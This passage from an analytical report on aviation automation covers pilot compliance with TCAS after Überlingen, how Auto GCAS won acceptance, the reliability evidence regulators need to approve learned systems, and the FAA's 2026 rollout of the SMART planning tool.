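| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the DHL jet to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 19 | The controller tells them the other aircraft is on their right, but it is on their left |
| 13 | The DHL crew reports a TCAS descent while the controller is busy at the other screen |
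| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |

The DHL crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down.

The investigators concluded that both crews had followed their own procedures. The Tupolev's manual put the controller's instructions first, while DHL's was based on American guidance that put TCAS first. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which pilots could take to mean that the controller had priority. The German broadcaster DW reported that European officials thought international rules obliged pilots to follow TCAS, while Russian officials expected pilots to consider both instructions and decide for themselves.

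An explanation that the other crew had been told to descend might have helped the Tupolev crew. The controller had given them a reason for descending ("I have crossing traffic"), while TCAS had given only a command. But even with an explanation, they would have had to choose between TCAS and the controller in 36 seconds, with a manual that favoured the controller. A rule could settle before the flight which one to follow.

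The German investigators asked for such a rule in October 2002. According to FlightGlobal, they wanted pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller said, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Japan made a similar request after a near-collision in 2001, in which a Boeing 747 crew also followed a controller's instruction to descend when TCAS commanded a climb. International rules changed as a result in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*.

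The rule did not end such errors. In 2011, a Hahn Air crew over Switzerland followed a controller's clearance to descend during a TCAS climb command, against company procedures. Their aircraft passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of an airliner. Both pilots were managers at the company, and the investigation found no explanation for what they did.

### How often pilots follow TCAS

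Estimates of compliance vary widely, mainly because researchers define it differently. The 2011 case comes from *TCAS RA Survey* (RA stands for resolution advisory), which also summarises a Eurocontrol survey of 3,800 pilots about the five years to 2017. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) used radar recordings from around large American airports, and *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used recordings from the busiest European airspace.

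| Source | What counted as following | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *TCAS RA Survey* | Pilots' own reports | About 89% |
| Londner and Moss, 80,955 climb or descend commands | Moving the right way at 400 feet a minute or more within 15 seconds | 56% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, strict method | Reaching the required vertical speed after 8 seconds | 38% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, lenient method | Reaching the speed that was achievable after 8 seconds | 55% |

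Pilots sometimes cannot meet the strict method's standard. If an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet a minute when the climb command comes, a pilot who reacts exactly as the designers assumed will barely have stopped the descent after eight seconds. The strict method classed 34% of responses as opposite to the command, compared with 1% under the lenient method. Many of the 34% came from pilots who had been told to level off and did so late.

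Even by the lenient method, pilots correctly followed only about 63% of commands to level off and about 31% of commands to climb or descend. In the few very close encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski examined, aircraft passed with more vertical separation when the crew followed a climb or descend command than when they did not respond.

Pilots in the survey most often said they had not followed a command because they could see the other aircraft and chose to avoid it themselves (45% of cases). In another 15% of cases they said the advisory ended before they could respond, and in 11% they said they were too close to the ground. International rules do not accept seeing the other aircraft as a reason to ignore a command, although American guidance does if the pilot is certain of safe separation. The pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and cannot see what the other crew is about to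 do.

Pilots were also less likely to follow a command that reversed what they were already doing. Excluding approaches to parallel runways, Londner and Moss found that pilots followed 47% of commands that reversed a climb or descent. Their figures imply a rate of about 68% for other commands. The Tupolev crew received a reversing command when TCAS told them to climb just after they had decided to descend.

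On parallel approaches, pilots followed only 7% of the commands to reverse their vertical direction. Nearly all such commands were to climb, which would have meant abandoning the landing, often because of an aircraft the pilots could see and knew was on its own approach. Londner and Moss also cite an analysis in which 51% of American resolution advisories came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet vertically. Ignoring an advisory is therefore not always dangerous, but frequent unnecessary advisories may lead pilots to trust their own judgement over TCAS.

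Pilots can want a system even if they disobey some of its commands. At a 1992 US congressional hearing, a representative of the Air Line Pilots Association said that "pilots would strongly oppose any efforts to turn TCAS off". The representative particularly valued the traffic display, which helped pilots follow what was happening around them at night and in poor visibility. This is a union's view rather than a survey result, but it suggests that information about surrounding traffic helped TCAS win acceptance, even without reasons for each command.

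### A fighter that pulls itself up

Auto GCAS is designed to prevent a different kind of accident, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented or have lost consciousness in a tight turn. A warning may not help a disoriented pilot, and neither a warning nor an explanation can help an unconscious one.

Engineers had been developing the system since at least 1983, and ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) reports "fierce resistance" from pilots. It could take control from them in low-level flight, where an unwanted pull-up might spoil an attack or put the aircraft in danger. The designers therefore ranked their priorities:

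1. Do no harm to the pilot or aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

The order implies that the designers would rather the system fail to prevent some crashes than interfere when it should not. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the designers decided when the system should act. Test pilots flew towards the ground in different conditions and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. They also rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

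The designers used these flights to set what they called a nuisance budget, the time between the moment pilots stop regarding an automatic recovery as a nuisance and the last moment a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. If a diving aircraft has six seconds until that last moment and the nuisance budget is 1.5 seconds, the system should wait at least 4.5 seconds, then act before the six seconds are up. Earlier warning systems used height above the ground, which does not show how soon the pilot must act.

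Two arrowheads, called chevrons, move toward each other on the pilot's head-up display as the system gets closer to acting. When they meet, the system levels the wings, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity), and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot doesn't need an explanation, because the system acts only to avoid hitting the ground.

Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure. If the tests were typical of real use, the true failure rate would be below about 1 in 560 pull-ups, with 95% confidence. By 2016 the Air Force had installed the system on more than 600 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

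Counting saves requires judging what would have happened without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three incidents as saves for the F-22, which has a different version of the system, while the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counted only one as definite.

### What built acceptance

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California and found that they trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. The developers of TCAS revised it in 1993 to reduce nuisance alerts at low altitude. Airbus has since added one function that reduces the number of resolution advisories in crowded airspace and another that helps crews fly them correctly, neither of which depends on giving pilots more reasons.

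Predictable behaviour also mattered to the test pilots. They liked the pull-up because it matched their training, much as some controllers preferred advisories close to their own solutions. They also said the chevrons helped them anticipate what the system would do. Lyons and colleagues warn, however, that by showing how much room is left, the chevrons could also encourage pilots to fly closer to the ground.

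The test pilots had seen the system work repeatedly, but most operational pilots will never need it. They rely on training and on what they hear from or about other pilots, including accounts of the system preventing crashes. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study, asking how their opinions had developed, how well they understood the system, what stories they had heard and whether the system affected how they flew. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* lists planned visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea, which would reach pilots who had no part in developing the system.

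Test pilots learned the logic of Auto GCAS partly by helping to design it. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) attribute the system's success to its technical solutions and to close agreement between the engineers and test pilots. Test pilots who had helped to set the nuisance budget knew why the system waited so long to act. In Lee and See's terms, they had information about process before they needed it, while other pilots would have to get it from training.

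Rules and training matter more for TCAS because the pilot has to carry out the command, and coordination works only if both crews obey. The pilot survey found that pilots react better in real encounters if their training includes unexpected advisories. But pilots practised some rarer commands, such as climbing or descending through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time.

None of these studies varied one factor while holding the others constant, so they cannot show how much each contributed. The evidence is strongest that having few nuisance activations helped, because the test pilots' comments agree with the radar data on when airline pilots ignore TCAS. Known saves probably reassured pilots too, but the evidence for this is weaker because pilots were gaining experience with the system over the same period. Lyons and several co-authors worked for the Air Force or NASA,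 which had helped develop the system.

### Narrow tasks and learned systems

TCAS and Auto GCAS do narrow tasks with fixed logic, so their history may not apply to systems that learn. A pilot who hears "climb" from TCAS knows another aircraft is too close, but an air traffic controller who sees "turn A right 15 degrees" may not know whether the reason is aircraft B, a storm or a fault in the system. Training can cover the single reason for a TCAS command, but not every reason for a turn in a busy sector.

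A neural network's logic, like Auto GCAS's, is fixed unless its developers change it, but its behavior in a new situation is harder to predict. An instructor can tell pilots when Auto GCAS will pull up, but may be unable to say when a network will turn an aircraft left instead of right.

Operators also risk less by obeying an emergency system than by ignoring it. According to early guidance, a typical TCAS manoeuvre would change an aircraft's height by only 300 to 500 feet, whereas ignoring a necessary command could kill everyone on board. A controller who rejects an ordinary advisory can usually choose another safe turn. Pilots' acceptance of emergency commands is therefore weak evidence that controllers would accept routine advice without explanation.

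Pilots tend to ignore TCAS when they can see the other aircraft or are already manoeuvring the other way, so they already have their own view of what to do. Experienced controllers usually have their own view too, and may disregard automated advice for the same reason. This supports the advice of Cocchioni and colleagues to focus explanations on disagreements.

These histories show that experts can accept automation without being given a reason for each action, although the pilots did have some information from the traffic display and the chevrons. Explanations might still have helped, but nobody compared the systems with versions that gave them.

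### ACAS X

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, falls between a fixed-rule system and a learned one. Engineers wrote much of the TCAS logic as rules and thresholds, such as the 35-second limit. For ACAS X, they specify how aircraft are likely to move and assign penalties to outcomes such as a near-collision or an unnecessary alert. A computer calculates which advisory has the lowest expected penalty in each situation and stores the results in a table. The table does not change during flight, but no simple list of rules explains every entry.

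The calculation can account for how likely pilots are to follow each command. Suppose that, when followed, a descend command would prevent a collision 99% of the time and a climb command 97% of the time. If pilots would follow 50% of the descend commands and 70% of the climb commands, and ignoring either would lead to a collision, the descend command would succeed about 50% of the time and the climb command about 68%, so the system should command a climb.

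Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million aircraft encounters with TCAS to test how much assumptions about pilot compliance matter. They estimated a higher risk of near-collision when they predicted the pilot's response to each encounter than when they used an average response rate. Pilots tended to respond less often in the more dangerous encounters. Designers who assume average compliance may therefore overestimate how safe a system is.

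EUROCONTROL's *Network Manager Operational Safety Study* examined in 2017 why pilots do not follow TCAS, and included ACAS X among future developments. Experience with TCAS suggests that pilots will accept ACAS X more readily if it gives fewer needless alerts, even if they cannot follow its calculations. This is a prediction from an older system, but radar data could test it by comparing how pilots respond to the two systems in similar encounters. Comparing overall compliance rates could mislead, because a system that gave fewer needless alerts would also give fewer of the commands that pilots most often ignore.

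## What sets the pace at which control tasks are automated

In 1987 the US Congress passed a law requiring airlines to install TCAS, a collision-avoidance system, so pilots had little say in when it was installed. Many researchers still expect operators' acceptance to set the pace of automation, and explanations to speed it up.

### The argument from explainability to adoption

The argument has three premises:

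1. Operators reject systems they do not understand.
2. Their rejection delays deployment.
3. Explanations help operators understand a system, and operators who understand it accept it.

If all three are true, a system with explanations should enter service sooner than the same system without them.

Not understanding an automated system keeps operators from accepting it in some cases but not others. Pilots accept TCAS and Auto GCAS without being given a reason for each action, and air traffic planners trust a delay-allocation algorithm that is a black box to them. Operators also reject advice for reasons unrelated to understanding. Controllers at Shannon rejected a quarter of the advisories that copied their own solutions, and others have objected to false alarms or to plans that would be hard to take over.

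Auto GCAS is the strongest evidence for the second premise, because fighter pilots resisted it fiercely and the designers changed their priorities in response. But engineers needed many of the same years to make the system work, so nobody can say how much of the delay the pilots caused. The paper mills, by contrast, had already installed their automated controllers when some operators refused to use them. An organisation can report that it has automated a task while its staff still do it by hand.

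The third premise has the weakest support. MAHALO's more transparent displays did not make controllers agree with its advisories more often. Explanations that do raise acceptance often raise it for wrong advice too. A regulator who saw this in a trial would have a reason to delay approval.

Even if all three premises held, winning operators' acceptance through explanations would bring a system into service earlier only if acceptance were the slowest step. Suppose safety approval takes six years, new data equipment takes four, and training and persuading operators takes two, all starting at the same time. Explanations that cut the operators' step to one year would not change the date. If they also helped engineers find faults, and this cut approval to five years, the system would enter service a year earlier. For safety-critical tasks, explanations therefore seem more likely to speed deployment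 by helping engineers and regulators than by persuading operators.

### Old equipment, money, staff and liability

An AI system that plans around storms needs weather, flight plans and airport capacity in a form it can read, and explaining its output would not make up for missing data. In June 2026, FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) described American controllers using numerous screens and spreadsheets to get this information because it is spread across different systems. FAA's *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)* describes the agency's software for managing traffic flow as ageing and gives five years for replacing it. FAA's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Plan* (2025) called the whole air traffic control system antiquated.

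An air traffic service may not have the money to replace its equipment. Congress appropriated $12.5 billion for American air traffic control in 2025, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026). Such funding can speed up automation regardless of what operators think of the technology.

A staff shortage gives managers a reason to automate, but it also leaves fewer controllers free to test a new tool or train on it. The letter describes American controllers as too few and already overworked. Labour agreements may also require a period of notice or consultation, which can delay a launch but may also reveal faults that would have taken longer to fix later.

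Liability makes employers and operators cautious. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of Skyguide, the company that ran the Zurich control centre, over the Überlingen collision. A controller who accepts a wrong advisory may also be held responsible. Explanations could increase that risk, because if the log shows that the controller opened an explanation before accepting, an employer could cite it as proof of an informed decision, even if the controller's oversight was only nominal. A union might then oppose both the explanations and the tool.

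No study has measured how much each of these causes contributes, and this probably varies by task. A tool that suggests departure times mainly needs data, money and someone in authority who wants it, whereas a system that keeps aircraft apart also needs strong evidence that it is safe.

### How regulators approve software that learns

Developers of conventional aviation software write down what each part must do, trace every piece of code to one of these requirements, and test the code against it. An inspector can check each of these steps without knowing how much pilots trust the software.

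The developers of a neural network can state that it must keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart, but they cannot trace that requirement to the weights that fulfill it. To address this, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed learning assurance, in which developers show that the training data cover the conditions in which the system will work, that they controlled the training process, and that the trained model performs well on data it has not seen.

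How much EASA asks for depends partly on how much of the task the system takes over. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning divides AI applications into the levels below and covers levels 1 and 2 in detail. The right-hand column applies the levels to the crossing example.

| Level | Division of the work | In the crossing example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system helps a person take in and analyse information | It marks A and B as a conflict |
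| 1B | It supports the person's decision | It advises turning A right by 15 degrees |
| 2A | It carries out tasks the person has assigned, under that person's direction | It sends the turn when the controller tells it to solve the conflict |
| 2B | It works with the person towards a shared goal, and both can adjust the plan | It and the controller settle between them which aircraft turns |
| 3A | It decides and acts, but the person can override it | It turns A, and the controller can cancel the turn |
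| 3B | It decides and acts, and nobody can override it | It turns A |

Most of the advisories in the experiments with controllers would be at level 1B.

EASA treats explanations for engineers and explanations for operators as separate requirements. Developers and certifiers need to understand how the model behaves to find faults and judge the evidence. Investigators need recorded data to reconstruct what the system did and why, and neither group has to read this information during a traffic conflict.

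According to the paper, developers should work out which outputs need to be explained to operators. These explanations should be clear, relevant to the decision, suited to the operator's expertise and given when the operator can use them, with further detail on request. This approach fits the experimental evidence better than explaining everything, since the experts in ARTIMATION preferred the display with the least explanation. A developer could comply by showing the closest distance beside the advised turn and keeping the rest of the explanation for training.

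In the concept paper, EASA also accepts that engineers may not be able to explain well enough how a system works. In that case it asks for other protection, such as monitoring the system's output or limiting what the system may do. EASA therefore does not treat a complete explanation as a condition of approval.

A concept paper offers guidance that is not legally binding. EASA published its first formal regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal sets out general specifications for level 1 and level 2 systems, and EASA planned a second proposal to fit them into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA left reinforcement learning, which many experimental conflict-resolution programs use, for later work.

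These rules will affect how far Europe can follow its plan for air traffic automation. The 2025 edition of the European ATM Master Plan, the EU's programme for modernising air traffic management, extends to 2045 and grades automation from 0 to 5. At the lower levels, the system supports the controller's decisions. At level 4 it handles the task alone within defined conditions, and at level 5 in all conditions. The plan can coordinate investment, but it cannot provide the evidence a regulator will want before a system reaches level 4.

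### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

These duties apply to air traffic systems only indirectly, through aviation rules. The Act amends the EU's main aviation safety regulation so that lawmakers must take the duties into account when they write rules for AI used as a safety component. EASA's proposal is partly an attempt to turn the duties into such rules.

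The Act lists power grids and road traffic among its high-risk uses, so it affects their operators more directly. It originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The timing for air traffic control depends more on when the aviation rules are ready.

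The Act's wording leaves a large question open because a display could let a controller interpret an advisory correctly without helping the controller reject a bad one, as several experiments found.

### The American approach

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out its approach to AI in aircraft. The FAA favours working within existing safety requirements and introducing AI in steps, starting where the risk is low. The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which continues to change in service. This distinction matters for approval because evidence about a learning system may no longer apply after the system changes.

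The roadmap also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, since that can blur who is responsible for it. On this view, an inspector has to judge whether the designers have shown that the equipment is safe, and an explanation matters only as far as it helps the designers show this.

The FAA both runs and regulates American air traffic control, so when it buys an AI tool for its own staff, it is also the regulator that the tool must satisfy. A White House memorandum, M-25-21, adds a check from outside aviation. According to the October letter from members of Congress, the memorandum classes AI in traffic control systems as high-impact. Agencies must test such AI before deployment, assess its impact with an independent review and train its operators.

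### Why a good record takes so long

Regulators could in principle judge a system by its record rather than by how it works, but building a sufficient record takes many hours of operation.

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing no failures in n hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

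e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A system with no failures in 1,000 hours could still fail as often as three times per 1,000 hours. To show that the rate is below one failure in 10 million hours, testers need about 30 million hours without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 47 million hours in total.

One sector open day and night provides 8,760 hours a year, so 30 million hours would take more than 3,400 years, or 34 years across a hundred sectors. The usual design target for failures that could destroy an airliner is stricter, at about one in a billion flight hours, and would take 3 billion hours to demonstrate. In 1993, the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing alone cannot establish failure rates this low.

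Updates make the problem worse. If developers retrain the network every six months, each version runs for only about 438,000 hours across a hundred sectors. A record with no failures over that time shows a failure rate below about one in 146,000 hours. Strictly speaking, the count starts again with the next version.

Simulation produces test hours much faster. A thousand simulators running at 100 times normal speed would reach 30 million hours in under two weeks. But the calculation assumes that test hours resemble hours in service. Simulated traffic contains only the kinds of surprise that somebody thought to include, which may leave out the failures that matter most. Real hours have the same problem if they come only from quiet sectors or good weather.

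### Whether explanations can supply missing evidence

An explanation of one advisory is evidence only about that advisory. If 10,000 explanations were sound and faithful, they would show that the system had good reasons for those 10,000 advisories, but not what it will do when an unfamiliar mix of traffic appears. Explanations written by a separate program are weaker evidence, because they may be wrong about the model in those same unfamiliar cases.

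Engineers can sometimes prove what an interpretable program will do. One example is the short program that checks a network's turns with the formulas for t and d. Engineers could prove that it blocks every turn that would bring two aircraft within 5 miles, as long as the reported positions and speeds are right and the pilots do as instructed. They would then not need 30 million hours of testing for the failures that the proof covers.

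Splitting the system into two parts also makes testing easier. Suppose the network proposes an unsafe turn at most once in 10,000 hours, and the checker misses at most one unsafe turn in 1,000. If misses are no more likely for the network's real errors than for those in the tests, together they let through at most one unsafe turn in 10 million hours. Testers can support the first figure with 30,000 failure-free hours and the second by showing the checker 3,000 unsafe turns, all of which it must catch. (Combining two 95% limits gives somewhat less than 95% confidence in the result.)

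The combined system's weak point is an error that makes both parts fail at once. If B's reported position is wrong, the network may propose a bad turn and the checker may approve it. If this happened once in a million hours, the combined system would fail ten times as often as the target allows, no matter how well each part did in its own tests.

Explanations could help most by exposing faults in the system. An engineer who sees that the network and the checker depend on the same radar feed knows to add a second source. Explanations can also reveal that the system made a correct turn for a bad reason, before that reason leads to a wrong turn. Finding such faults improves the system but does not prove that none remain.

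They may also shorten the delay after something goes wrong. If investigators can trace a bad advisory to one rule, the system's operator might suspend only the function that uses that rule, and engineers could argue that most of the earlier record still applies after the repair. That argument would be harder to make for a retrained network. Regulators would still have to decide how much of the old record to accept.

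### SMART in the United States

The FAA's newest AI tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), entered service much faster than these calculations would suggest, mainly because it does a different job. It predicts congestion and recommends changes to schedules and routes. According to the FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, it analyses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other constraints to find problems before flights depart.

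Suppose storms are likely to close part of the airspace west of Washington at 5 p.m. SMART might recommend that some flights leave earlier and others take a southern route. It would not recommend that a controller turn aircraft A right by 15 degrees. It would probably count as level 1B on EASA's scale.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 June | The FAA announces a contract with the company Air Space Intelligence |
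| 21 September | Limited use begins around Washington |
| 9 October | Members of Congress ask the FAA to pause it |
| 10 November | The FAA extends it to all 22 en-route control centres |
| 13 November | A telecommunications failure stops flights nationwide |
| 24 November | 24 House Democrats ask for proof of validation |

People make the decisions at several points. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reported that FAA staff must review SMART's recommendations. SMART does not control aircraft. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) describes officials at the FAA's command centre in Virginia passing recommendations to regional facilities, where controllers can follow or ignore them. According to the fact sheet, controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

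Under this arrangement, it is unclear whether controllers can override a recommendation after their facility's managers have accepted it, a question raised in the October letter. If they cannot, a traffic manager would have the final say, and the controller would receive the resulting traffic. An explanation for the manager would then not help the controller.

#### Cost and first results

The letter lists a cost of $875 million over 12 years, about $73 million a year, all of it for SMART. But the contract the FAA announced in June also covers the replacement for its traffic flow software, so SMART's share may be smaller.

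By 10 November, according to the FAA, 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel each (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). That is between three and four flights a day, and about 30 hours of flying time saved in total. The results cover only the first seven weeks in one region, so they are a poor guide to nationwide savings. They also lack a comparison with routing without SMART. Traffic managers already rerouted flights before it existed and might have found some of the same routes.

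#### Objections and replies

The members of Congress who wrote in October had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. They had heard that some frontline workers learned of the launch only days before it, and that others did not learn of it at all. They warned that overworked people tend to rely too much on automated recommendations, and asked how SMART performs in severe weather or with degraded data. They also objected to the choice of Washington, where a collision between an airliner and a military helicopter killed 67 people in January 2025.

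Rose (2026) reported in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* that critics said SMART would not solve the bigger problems of air traffic control.

The speed of the expansion added to the concern. The October letter was written on the understanding that a 90-day evaluation would come before nationwide use, but the FAA extended SMART to every en-route centre on the 50th day. In September, *Feds Begin Leaving The Skies To AI In DC* (Chemello, 2026) had given 2028 as the expected date for full use at airports across the country, though covering every en-route centre may not be the same as full use. The November letter said its writers had "yet to receive any substantive information" proving proper validation. It also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace.

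The FAA's main reply is that SMART is only advisory. It ruled SMART out as a cause of the November failure, noting that the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. This answers the fear that faulty software could steer aircraft into each other, but not the questions about training or about what happens if a bad forecast leaves controllers with too many flights in one sector.

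#### What part explanation played

Neither the fact sheet nor the June announcement says that SMART gives reasons for its recommendations. Both promise a shared picture of schedules, weather and capacity, which could help a traffic manager judge a recommendation, as a solution space diagram helps a controller. But the FAA presents this picture as a planning aid, not as a way to build trust in the AI.

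Explanations from FAA officials did matter. *Inside Airlines' Panic as FAA Pushed New AI Tool*, a Politico article reposted by LampLighter (2026), reported that airlines spent weeks confused by the agency's vague plans. Their confusion eased when officials told them how the agency would use the tool. The planned launch had also become more modest, which may have reassured the airlines as much as the explanation did. On the day SMART launched, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia called for the FAA to suspend it, but a later conversation with the agency's administrator relieved some of his worries, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026).

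In Lee and See's terms, these were explanations of purpose. They told people what the tool was for and what it would not do, and could be given without access to the model.

SMART went from contract to nationwide use in 20 weeks. Three factors explain this speed better than explainability does. SMART works hours or days ahead, so its mistakes are less immediately dangerous than a wrong heading. It also had a powerful sponsor in the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, who was personally leading the project, according to The Air Current. Finally, the FAA could put the tool into its own control centres without persuading an outside customer.

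The case suggests that an air traffic service will deploy AI that doesn't explain its recommendations, at least for planning. It doesn't show whether explanations would make staff use SMART more, because 180 reroutes could be most of the tool's recommendations or a small fraction. The FAA could find out by recording how many recommendations each centre accepts, then adding explanations at some centres and not others.
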